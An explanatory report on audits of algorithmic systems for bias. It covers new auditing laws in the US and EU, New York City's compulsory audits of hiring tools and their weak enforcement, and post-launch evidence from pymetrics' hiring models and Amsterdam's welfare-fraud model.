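A recognised standard can make such claims less reliable, rather than more, if it is vague. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) studied audits of probabilistic genotyping software, which estimates how strongly DNA from a crime scene points to a particular person. US laboratories have to test this software before using it in criminal cases, and in 2020 a forensic standards board published a standard for the tests, called ASB 018. The researchers compared the standard with five public reports from American laboratories, all on a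 program called STRmix, and concluded that every report could count as compliant.

The reports still left important questions open. DNA from a crime scene may come from several people, and an analyst has to tell the software how many. Two laboratories tested the software using the true number, which analysts do not know in a real case. A New York laboratory that used analysts' estimates found that they were too low for 25 of 40 five-person samples, and the software then missed some people whose DNA was present. Elsewhere in its report, the laboratory assumed that a trained analyst would notice and correct odd results, but it did not test this.

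Laboratories also often receive mixed DNA from relatives, which makes false matches more likely. Only two of the five audits made mixtures specifically to test this. The standard was meant to get laboratories to set limits on when they would use the software, based on the failures they found, but none of the five reports included such limits.

The wording of the standard allowed these gaps. It required laboratories to "address" or "consider" certain factors without specifying a minimum test, so a laboratory could comply by including a sentence in a report. This matters in court, where one federal judge counted compliance with the standard in favour of admitting DNA evidence. In two other cases, judges excluded results because the samples fell outside the range the laboratory had tested, so clear limits can protect defendants.

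The researchers deliberately read the standard as permissively as they could, and an official assessor might be stricter. Three of the reports were older than the standard, and only one included a claim of compliance. About 100 such reports probably exist, so the five studied may not be typical. Two of the researchers also frequently testify in cases that involve this software. The study shows that a claim of compliance can mean little, but not that STRmix is unreliable or works worse for any ethnic group. If a standard for hiring tools told auditors to "consider" disabled applicants, a vendor could comply without asking any disabled people to try the product.

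### Proposed remedies and their costs

One proposed remedy is to control who may call themselves an auditor, and California is trying a mild version. *AB 1405*, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires the state to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, 2026). From that date, only registered auditors may audit the controls a company needs to comply with state law.

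The law bars auditors from checking their own work and from seeking a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version of the bill would also have barred them from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit, but legislators dropped that rule. Auditors must state what they did not assess and what evidence they could not get. These disclosures would have made HireVue's claims harder to exaggerate if the public had seen the report. But the auditor doesn't have to give the report to anyone except the company.

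A companion law, SB 813, creates a more selective status, "independent verification organization," for organizations with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The state must publish the criteria by 2028. These organizations may charge the companies they assess, but the fee can't depend on the result. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the final text, no company has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit under the law's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

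That last provision differs greatly from the original bill. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes a version that would have protected developers from civil claims if a private body had certified their system. Given what the DNA study found about compliance, this immunity would have been dangerous, because an injured person could have lost the right to sue over a fault that the audit never tested for.

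Business groups opposed the California laws, though OpenAI supported both. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the Business Software Alliance argued that the state was creating its own rules while national and international standards were still developing. At a hearing on AB 1405 summarised by Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce called the register premature because there were no objective standards for judging auditors. The concern is fair because a register can lend credibility to poor auditors as well as good ones. To limit this risk, AB 1405 requires the state to say that registration is not an endorsement.

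Better standards would answer part of the Chamber's objection. Jin and colleagues recommend that standards specify who must do what, which tests are the minimum, and what steps come between testing and a decision. They also want people other than the standards' users to help write them, because an industry that writes its own rules will tend to prefer flexibility. But standards can take years to arrive. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for standards on high-risk AI. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management.

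Legal protection for outside researchers would help where no company wants an audit. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to request data from the largest online platforms and search engines. It also requires those companies to pay for an independent audit every year and publish the report, though they can remove confidential information. The law covers risks such as discrimination but does not apply to an ordinary hiring tool.

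In the 2022 survey, 82% of people who work on audits wanted the law to require some disclosure, but they split almost evenly between publishing everything, including the audit's code, and publishing only the main measurements. Companies object that disclosure could reveal trade secrets. That is a good reason to withhold a model's code or training data, but not selection rates, sample sizes, the audit date or the groups left out, because a competitor could not rebuild a résumé tool from those.

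Cost is a stronger objection, especially for small developers. A full audit needs specialist staff, demographic data and often several rounds of testing. Legislators can reduce the burden by requiring audits only for high-stakes systems, which 53% of the survey's respondents preferred. They can also accept one audit under several laws, as SB 813 directs the state to do where practicable. If an audit is still too expensive, the developer of a high-stakes tool may not be able to afford to sell it responsibly.

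### The law in December 2026

Apart from New York City's rules for hiring tools, the main laws rarely require an outside bias audit:

| Law or policy | Does it require a bias audit? |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No outside audit for hiring tools, but their developers will have to check for bias |
| EU Digital Services Act | Yearly outside audits for the largest platforms, not specifically about bias |
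| Colorado's AI law | No |
| California's employment rules | No, but testing can help an employer in court |
| California's AB 1405 and SB 813 | No; they regulate or recognise auditors |
| US federal discrimination law | No, but employers can still be liable for disparate impact |

The EU AI Act classes systems used for hiring, credit scoring and education, among others, as high-risk. Developers of these systems will have to look for and correct biases in their data, keep technical records and assess whether the systems comply with the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by their deadline generally do not have to meet the duties unless their design changes significantly.

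For most high-risk uses, the developer does this assessment itself. According to the 2026 regulation, among the uses the Act lists as high-risk, officially approved outside assessors currently deal only with biometric systems like face recognition, although Verma and colleagues describe them as responsible for hiring systems too. A European vendor of the résumé tool could therefore comply without any outside audit, though regulators will be able to demand its records and impose fines.

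The regulation also addresses the shortage of demographic data by letting developers and users of AI process sensitive information, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and they must delete the information when they no longer need it. They also may not give other parties access to the data, which could hinder outside auditors. A company that wants an independent check may have to run the tests itself, using the auditor's design.

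Colorado has retreated from a more demanding law. Its 2024 AI act would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and most users to assess each system's impact every year. The legislature delayed the act to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with Senate Bill 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. The new law relies mainly on telling people when software has influenced an important decision, explaining unfavourable outcomes and offering human review. These measures would help a rejected applicant challenge a decision, but they give vendors less reason to look for patterns of discrimination across thousands of applicants.

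Since October 2025, California's employment rules have stated that the ban on job discrimination applies to automated systems, and they require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) explains that employers can't escape liability because software made or influenced the decision. The rules do not require an audit, but a court may consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and recent the testing was, and what the employer did about the results. This weakens the argument lawyers made in 2022 against testing, because an employer that never tested has no evidence of testing to show the court. An employer that found a problem and ignored it may be even worse off.

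A newer California law prohibits employers from relying solely on AI when they discipline or dismiss workers, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). Human review may catch an obvious mistake in one worker's case, but a manager who sees one case at a time is unlikely to notice that the software gives lower scores to a whole group.

Federal agencies are moving the other way. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. The EEOC later told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact, and it has also withdrawn its selection guidelines. Workers can still sue, but they now have to find a lawyer and obtain evidence that a federal investigator might once have gathered.

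*Mobley v. Workday* shows how much pressure a private lawsuit can put on a company. In July 2024 the judge allowed Derek Mobley to argue that Workday had acted as an agent of the employers who used its software, so vendors may be liable as well as the employers they supply. In May 2025 she gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age-discrimination claim. Workday had told the court that its customers used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

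A lawsuit can also give outsiders access that no voluntary audit would. Courts can order a company to hand over records, and each side can hire experts to analyse them. But lawsuits are slow and expensive, they can be brought only after somebody has been harmed, and the records may stay confidential if the parties settle. The *Mobley* rulings make an audit prudent for a vendor like the résumé tool's, but they don't specify what it should contain.

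The federal government has recently secured promises of outside audits, but for a different purpose. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The announced timetable does not include bias in the auditors' remit. The standards could add it, but the administration is abandoning disparate-impact enforcement and seems unlikely to ask for impact ratios. Even a broad audit of these six companies would not cover an employer who builds a hiring tool on one of their models and sets the minimum score for an interview.

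## New York City's compulsory audits of hiring tools

New York City was the first place to make employers publish bias audits of commercial hiring software. The city council passed Local Law 144 in 2021, and the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since July 2023. Researchers have searched for the audits, analysed their figures and interviewed the auditors. Their findings are useful outside New York because they show how employers respond to a law that requires an audit but not any particular result.

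### What the law requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion. According to the law firm DLA Piper in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules limit that phrase to cases where the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. The New York City Administrative Code also excludes ordinary tools such as spreadsheets, calculators and junk email filters.

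Whether the law covers a tool therefore depends on how the employer uses it. If two employers buy the same résumé-ranking tool, one that interviews whoever scores highest needs an audit, while one that gives the score and a recruiter's opinion equal weight does not. Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, and applicants can't tell how an employer uses the tool.

An employer covered by the law may use a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The auditor must have no financial stake in the tool or the employer, but the employer or the vendor can pay for the work. Most of these audits are therefore contracted, although they count as independent under the law.

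The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. If the tool selects people, the auditor compares the share of each group that it selects. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the sample's median.

The median is a convenient cutoff, but few employers interview half their applicants. Suppose the résumé tool scores 1,000 White and 1,000 Black applicants. If 520 White and 480 Black applicants score above the median, the impact ratio for Black applicants is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 200, of whom 130 are White and 70 are Black, the ratio for interviews is 0.54. The law requires the auditor to report the first ratio but not the second.

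The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. After public comments on its draft rules, DCWP (2023) required the summary to include the number of people the auditor left out because their race or sex was unknown, and allowed the auditor to omit the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The employer must also tell candidates that it uses the tool and how to request an alternative, though it doesn't have to provide one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it.

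The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one. Under the New York City Administrative Code, each day of use without a valid audit is a separate violation, so a year of daily use could cost an employer about $547,000.

The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. Rejected applicants could still sue under other laws.

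### The search for published audits

For *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) asked 155 Cornell University students to look for the audits as a job applicant might. In October and November 2023, the students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

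The other 95% weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover their tools. An employer might also have been unaware of the law, still been looking for an auditor, emailed its notice to applicants, hidden the documents deep in its website, or withheld a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer needed one.

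The researchers checked their findings by emailing the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two supplied audits that the researchers had missed, which suggests that real applicants would miss some too. The employers in the sample mostly recruited graduates for professional jobs, so the study is a poor guide to hiring in shops, restaurants or warehouses.

The audits that employers did publish were mostly favourable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Most tools may treat groups roughly equally, but employers also have a strong reason to publish only favourable results, since a low ratio could help an applicant who sues. One employer had removed its audit before the study began, and an archived copy showed ratios below 0.8 for two groups. The employer did not explain the removal and may simply have stopped using the tool.

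Several auditors told a related team of researchers that clients had paid for an audit the law required and then declined to publish it. They also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. Auditors benefit if people think hiring tools need auditing, so their estimate may be too high. But their accounts of unpublished audits fit the published figures, and are a reason not to assume that the nine low ratios are typical of hiring tools in New York.

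### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. DCWP kept no public collection, so the search took hundreds of hours. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results would have been lost if nobody had saved them.

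The researchers found 44 reports from 31 organisations. A report can cover several tools or jobs, and the 44 reports contained 116 audits in total. Of these, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is consistent with the earlier finding of nine low ratios out of 386, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and is counted here if even one is low.

It also doesn't mean that half of the tools discriminate. The low ratios all came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex combined, where some groups are very small. None came from comparing men with women overall. When Gerchick and colleagues looked at each set of results separately, such as all the ratios by race for one tool, 23% included a ratio below 0.8. In 41% of the sets with such a low ratio, a non-White group had a rate less than four-fifths of a White group's. The rest showed no clear pattern, so some of the low ratios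 may be due to chance.

The ratios are also hard to compare. The city's definition divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group, so no ratio can exceed 1. But 54% of the audits included a ratio above 1, because the auditors had used a different comparison group. Suppose a tool selects 60% of a very small group, 50% of White applicants and 42% of Black applicants. An auditor who compares Black applicants with White applicants would report a ratio of 0.84, while the city's definition gives 0.70.

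Three-quarters of the reports used historical data from real applicants. The rules let auditors use test data when there is too little historical data for a statistically significant audit, and 16% of the reports did so. In at least one case, a random-number function generated the applicants' scores. Random scores give large groups nearly equal results whatever the tool does, so such an audit provides no evidence about the tool. Another set of test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

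Historical data can be misleading too, because auditors may pool data from several employers. Wright and colleagues read the rules as requiring each employer to contribute some of its own data. Gerchick and colleagues warn that an audit could still contain very little or no data from the employer using it. The published report often omits how much of the data came from the employer that posted it.

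Audits of HireVue tools at JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington contained some identical figures, which Gerchick and colleagues think probably came from the same underlying analyses. Pooling data across employers can be legitimate, and it helps an employer that has few applicants. But someone applying to JetBlue wants to know how JetBlue's version of the tool treats its own applicants, at the cut-off JetBlue uses. A pooled figure can hide a problem at one company or in a single job.

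The researchers also could not identify the job in 62% of the audits. In 86%, they could not identify when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires employers to disclose that date.

### How much missing answers could hide

The most common gap was missing data on the race or sex of some applicants, which occurred in 83% of the audits. In several audits, the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest.

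Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference the missing people could make. Suppose x applicants have not stated their race. In the extreme case, all of them belong to the group in question, and the tool selected either none of them or all of them. The group's true selection rate must then lie between these limits:

selected ÷ (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) ÷ (applied + x)

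Here "selected" and "applied" count only the group's known members. Dividing each limit by the selection rate of the most selected group gives a range for the impact ratio. For simplicity, the researchers leave the other groups' rates unchanged.

Suppose the résumé tool recommends 100 of 200 White applicants and 45 of 100 Black applicants. Their selection rates are 50% and 45%, so the published ratio for Black applicants is 0.90. Another 50 applicants did not state their race:

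| Assumption about the 50 applicants | Black selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor leaves them out | 45 of 100 (45%) | 0.90 |
| All are Black, and the tool recommended none | 45 of 150 (30%) | 0.60 |
| All are Black, and the tool recommended all | 95 of 150 (63%) | 1.27 |
| 17 are Black, and the tool recommended none of those 17 | 45 of 117 (38%) | 0.77 |

In the third row, Black applicants would have the highest selection rate, and the ratio for White applicants would be 0.79. So the missing answers could hide a breach of the four-fifths rule for either group.

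Among the audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70% of the ratios could each fall below 0.8 in the extreme case. They could not all do so at once, because the calculation assigns the same missing people to each group in turn, and those people can't belong to all of the groups.

The researchers also tried a milder assumption, that the missing applicants have the same mix of groups as the known ones. The last row of the table matches this assumption, since a third of the applicants who stated their race are Black. Under it, the share of ratios that could fall below 0.8 drops to 28%. Even this figure is pessimistic, because it still assumes that the tool rejected every missing member of the group. On the other hand, some groups may decline to answer more often than others.

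Auditors could narrow the range without asking anyone for more information. The tool's records show which of the 50 applicants of unknown race it recommended. If it recommended 20 of them, the lowest possible Black selection rate would be 45 of 130, and the highest would be 65 of 120. With the White rate still at 50%, the ratio would be between 0.69 and 1.08, rather than between 0.60 and 1.27. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that laws require auditors to report the selection rate for applicants whose race is unknown, but New York's law requires only the number of these applicants.

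Some auditors gave favourable verdicts despite missing data. BABL AI's audits of a matching tool from Eightfold recorded that the tool had "passed" various standards, although the audits lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published BABL AI audit that recorded any failure, but clients can keep failed audits private, so BABL AI may have failed some tools.

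### What the auditors said

For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 practitioners and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024 to find out how auditors did this work. Most of the auditors liked the law's aims but didn't think it worked well. Several blamed lobbying by vendors and large employers for the law's narrow definition of which tools it covers.

Getting data was one of the auditors' main difficulties. The law places its duties on employers, but the vendor usually runs the software and holds the records. Some vendors resisted sharing them, and non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers were another obstacle. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" to get enough data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the rules leave auditors to work out how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect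 and how to interpret it.

This freedom makes it easy to produce a flattering audit. An auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The rules allow an audit to leave out some historical data, such as a particular period, if the summary discloses the choice, but this does little to help readers who can't see what the omitted data would have shown.

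Some of the demographic data was guesswork. The city prohibits auditors from inferring people's race or sex, but interviewees said that some auditors did so from names anyway. One client had no records of gender, so it assumed that half its applicants were men and half were women because that is roughly true of the US population. Auditors can't calculate a meaningful impact ratio by sex without knowing which applicants were women.

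The interviewees also disagreed about what an auditor is. Some prepared clients for an audit, some carried out the audit, some advised on how to fix problems, and some certified other people's work. A few firms combined these roles. Some interviewees believed that auditors could give advice and remain independent, and one said that helping clients manage their data improved the audit. Others refused to call themselves auditors because they gave advice. In financial auditing, US law bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Under the New York law, some companies did early audits in-house, on the grounds that a different department counted as independent.

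### How the city enforced the law

In a December 2025 review, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, concluded that DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 was "ineffective".

DCWP had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and whether employers had posted the results properly. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells such audits and produced about a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection.

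The 17 potential violations are unconfirmed, and one company could account for several of them. But the gap between one and 17 is too large for a few borderline cases to explain. DLA Piper reports that DCWP had not used its own formal procedure for the reviews or consulted the city's technology office. All 32 companies had published something, so the comparison leaves out employers that used a tool without publishing an audit.

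DCWP relied mainly on complaints to find those employers, and its complaints system worked badly. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of them never reached DCWP. The hotline told one caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. Even a well-run hotline would receive few complaints, because applicants seldom know whether software affected a decision or whether the law covers it.

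DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and had limited resources. The small number of complaints is weak support for the first claim, since most of the test complaints were misrouted. The point about resources is more persuasive, because checking an audit properly takes technical skill and the department has many other laws to enforce.

Accounts differ on how far DCWP could go without a complaint. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to investigate proactively. Timko and Schmidt report that, in the Comptroller's view, the law allows proactive enforcement but the department rarely attempted it.

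DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to give clearer instructions for complaints, train its staff, consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools where appropriate. It declined to study why it receives so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller found, though it may look at some of them. In January 2026 DLA Piper advised employers to prepare for more investigations and higher penalties. The changes DCWP agreed to should improve how it handles complaints and reviews published audits, but they would do less about employers that publish no audits and attract no complaints.

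### A public record or false assurance?

One argument for the law is that it created a public record of audits. Before 2023, outsiders rarely saw impact ratios for commercial hiring tools. Gerchick and colleagues could criticise the 116 audits only because employers, vendors and auditors had published them. The Comptroller's check of DCWP also relied on this record, since its 32 companies came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the ACLU had compiled.

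The law also created demand for auditors. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the audits had led clients to document their systems and discuss responsible AI, and another said that staff outside technical teams had realised they could have a say in how their company used AI. An employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for New York jobs. An auditor compared the law to a first pancake, which usually turns out badly but makes later ones better.

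These benefits are real, but they aren't evidence that the law has reduced discrimination. An employer that gives up its software goes back to human recruiters, who may be more biased. A market for audits protects applicants only if the audits are good, and many firms in this market earn more from advice than from auditing.

Critics on the other side say the law gives false assurance. When it took effect, one news headline said companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". One vendor claimed its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not state how many applicants were in each group. Another vendor's dashboard marked every result green based only on test data.

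This charge is convincing where applicants and employers are concerned. An applicant who found one of these audits usually could not tell whether it covered the job, employer or cut-off that applied to them. The audit would also leave out age and disability. The public record is mainly useful to researchers with time to find the reports and work out what they omit.

The law also makes it risky for employers to disclose poor results. Publishing an impact ratio of 0.6 gives rejected applicants evidence for a lawsuit, while an employer that withholds the result or decides its tool is out of scope risks a fine that DCWP has rarely tried to impose. Wright and colleagues suggest that this makes it safer for companies to hide data than to reduce discrimination.

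A safe harbour protecting employers from liability over the results they publish might lead them to publish more unfavourable ones. But it could leave applicants with proof of a disparity and no way to act on it, much like the immunity that California's legislators dropped from SB 813. Stricter enforcement of the duty to publish seems a better first step, because it makes withholding results more expensive without taking away anyone's right to sue.

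Enforcement would be easier if the law covered every tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer says it uses the output, as Wright and colleagues propose. Like Gerchick and colleagues, they also want a central public collection of audits, so that nobody has to search hundreds of websites. Wright and colleagues suggest a minimum impact ratio too, but admit that any number would be arbitrary. A fixed minimum would penalize some employers for chance results in small groups. Requiring employers to investigate a low ratio and publish an explanation would avoid that and still go further than the present law.

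To make an informed choice, applicants would also need the human recruiter's impact ratio, which New York doesn't require employers to calculate. If the résumé tool has an impact ratio of 0.85 for Black applicants, a Black applicant might reasonably prefer a human recruiter. But the recruiter's ratio could be worse, say 0.70.

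## What happened after launch to systems that had been tested

An audit can meet every legal requirement and still be a poor guide to how a system will treat people. Researchers need test results and records of what happened to real users to find out how well tests predict later harm, and they have both for very few systems. The best evidence comes from a hiring vendor and a city government that let outsiders examine their data.

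### Why nobody knows how much testing catches

The most useful figure would be the share of post-launch harms that earlier tests had flagged. A low share would mean the tests need to improve, while a high share would mean the main problem is companies that launch products despite bad results.

Nobody has calculated the share of harmful faults that testers find before launch for any large group of AI systems, and estimating it from publicly known harms would be misleading. Suppose a set of products has 100 harmful faults. Testers find 70 of them, and the companies fix 60 and launch with the other 10. Users later discover 15 of the 30 faults that the testers missed, and nobody ever discovers the rest. An outsider would see 25 harms after launch, 10 of which the testers had flagged. That is 40%, although the testers found 70% of all the faults.

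The public rarely learns about faults that companies fix before launch, because a company has little reason to announce that it nearly launched a biased product. Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* describes a study of 18 vendors of hiring assessments and says that the industry rarely discloses details of its methods. Many harms after launch also go unnoticed, since a rejected applicant can't see how the same software scored everyone else.

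Some systems have no earlier test to compare with. Lighthouse Reports, the investigative newsroom behind *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, asked other public bodies about similar models. Rotterdam had never run code to check whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

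The cases below became public mostly because something went wrong, so they can't show how often testing succeeds. They are more useful for finding out why a test missed a harm or why a correct result made no difference.

### Pymetrics and its hiring games

Pymetrics, which drew an open letter of protest over an audit it paid for, screens applicants with short online games instead of résumés. The games are supposed to measure traits such as risk tolerance and processing speed. For each job, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from random players in its database. The model then scores applicants and labels them "recommend" or "do not recommend".

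Pymetrics tested every model before launch on a separate group of past players, usually more than 10,000, with equal numbers from each racial group and each sex. If any group's impact ratio fell below 0.8, a data scientist searched for a less biased combination of game features. Pymetrics said it would not launch a model that failed the test.

In 2020, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues examined seven completed pymetrics models, with full data for one of them. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* reports that they fed the company's software manipulated data about current employees but could not get it to approve a biased model. They also found that nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from uploading an unchecked model. To prevent this, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable. The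 full report, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues' *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, concludes that pymetrics "passed this audit".

The contract left out several things, including combinations of race and sex and whether the games predict job performance. It also left out pymetrics' yearly re-testing of its models on real applicants. The audit was therefore good evidence that pymetrics ran its pre-launch test as described, but it provided no evidence about what happened to job applicants.

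*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provided that evidence. Pymetrics gave the researchers its records under an agreement that did not let the company edit or veto the research. The data cover 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

When the researchers pooled all the applications, they found that the models had recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. This result matched pymetrics' own published analysis, which had also combined different jobs.

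The researchers then looked at each position separately, with enough data to examine 772 for adverse impact on Black applicants. In 136 of these (17.6%), the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple tests, 82 positions (10.6%) remained.

These positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, more than a quarter of that group's total. If the models had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most favoured group, another 11,513 of those applications (about 29%) would have gone forward. Asian applicants faced adverse impact in 5.3% of the positions examined for them, and those affected positions received 14.7% of their applications.

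Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* illustrates the difference with an example in which high rates for Black applicants in warehouse jobs cancel out low rates in finance jobs. The more likely main explanation here is that many positions with small gaps diluted the large ones. Cancelling probably played a smaller part, because White applicants faced adverse impact in only 0.5% of positions, so few jobs showed the opposite bias.

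Even sorting the positions by occupation did not reveal the problem. In computing and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, which passes, but 8 of the 48 positions had adverse impact after the correction.

### How strong is the pymetrics evidence?

Chance is unlikely to explain most of these findings. The correction should keep false alarms to about 4 of the 82 positions. The actual number of false alarms may be somewhat higher, because the researchers compared each group with whichever group had the highest rate in that position, and a group can have the highest rate partly by chance.

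Missing data is a bigger problem. Race was unknown for about 60% of applicants. Wilson and colleagues report that more than 75% of players complete pymetrics' demographic survey, but employers can decide not to let pymetrics ask. Much of the missing data may therefore come from employers' choices, not from applicants who declined to answer.

Bommasani and colleagues expect that their results underestimate the total harm, because they could not count people of unknown race and had to leave out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. That expectation is reasonable for the number of people affected. But as in New York's audits, because of the missing answers, the true ratio for any one position could be higher or lower than the calculated one.

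Adverse impact also doesn't prove illegal discrimination. The researchers had no independent evidence of who would have done each job well and did not know whether pymetrics could have built an equally useful model with a smaller gap. Only 16% of applicants gave the United States as their country, and more than half gave none, so US law may not cover many of the positions.

*Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that pymetrics' owner, Harver, had not responded to a request for comment when the study came out, and the company seems not to have replied publicly since. In pymetrics' defence, it shared data that most vendors keep secret. Its adjustments may also have prevented larger gaps, since nobody knows how the models would have performed without them.

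An available test would have caught the problem soon after launch. Positions received 2,404 applications on average, enough for pymetrics to calculate many of the ratios itself and repeat the check as more people applied. Its yearly re-tests may have found some of the gaps, but its published analysis gave only combined results. Catching the gaps before launch would have been harder, because the models had already passed tests on past players. Pymetrics could have chosen test players who resembled the likely applicants for each job, but it would have had to guess who would apply.

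### Amsterdam's welfare checks

Amsterdam tried harder than most governments to build a fair system, and it let journalists examine the result. Its model, Smart Check, assessed new welfare applications and flagged some for closer investigation. Investigators may ask for bank statements or visit applicants at home, so a mistake can harm someone even if the city later pays the benefit.

Amsterdam trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city also consulted the accounting firm Deloitte, its own data-protection officer and a council representing welfare recipients. The council's feedback led the city to remove age and other variables, but its members still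 wanted the project stopped. Their objection, which no bias test could have settled, was that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

In 2022 the city ran the model on applications from the previous year. Staff checked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. In an example that Lighthouse Reports gives from the original model, different measures of fairness led to different conclusions:

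| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on the first three measures, but on the last, a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. By that measure, the model was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one.

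The city corrected the model by reweighting its training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. It did the opposite among cases that had not deserved investigation. The reweighted model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of the two groups.

The city then used the corrected model on real applications for about three months in 2023. This time it was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer. It was barely better than the old process at finding applications that needed investigating. In November 2023 the city announced it would shelve the project.

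Lighthouse Reports gives no margins of error for these gaps, so it is hard to tell how much of the reversal could be chance. The city ran the journalists' tests on its own computers because privacy law prevented it from sharing individual records, and it could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. Deciding who deserved investigation also involved judgement, so some of the flags counted as wrong may be disputable. But the failure to reduce investigations was a good reason to stop, however fairness is measured.

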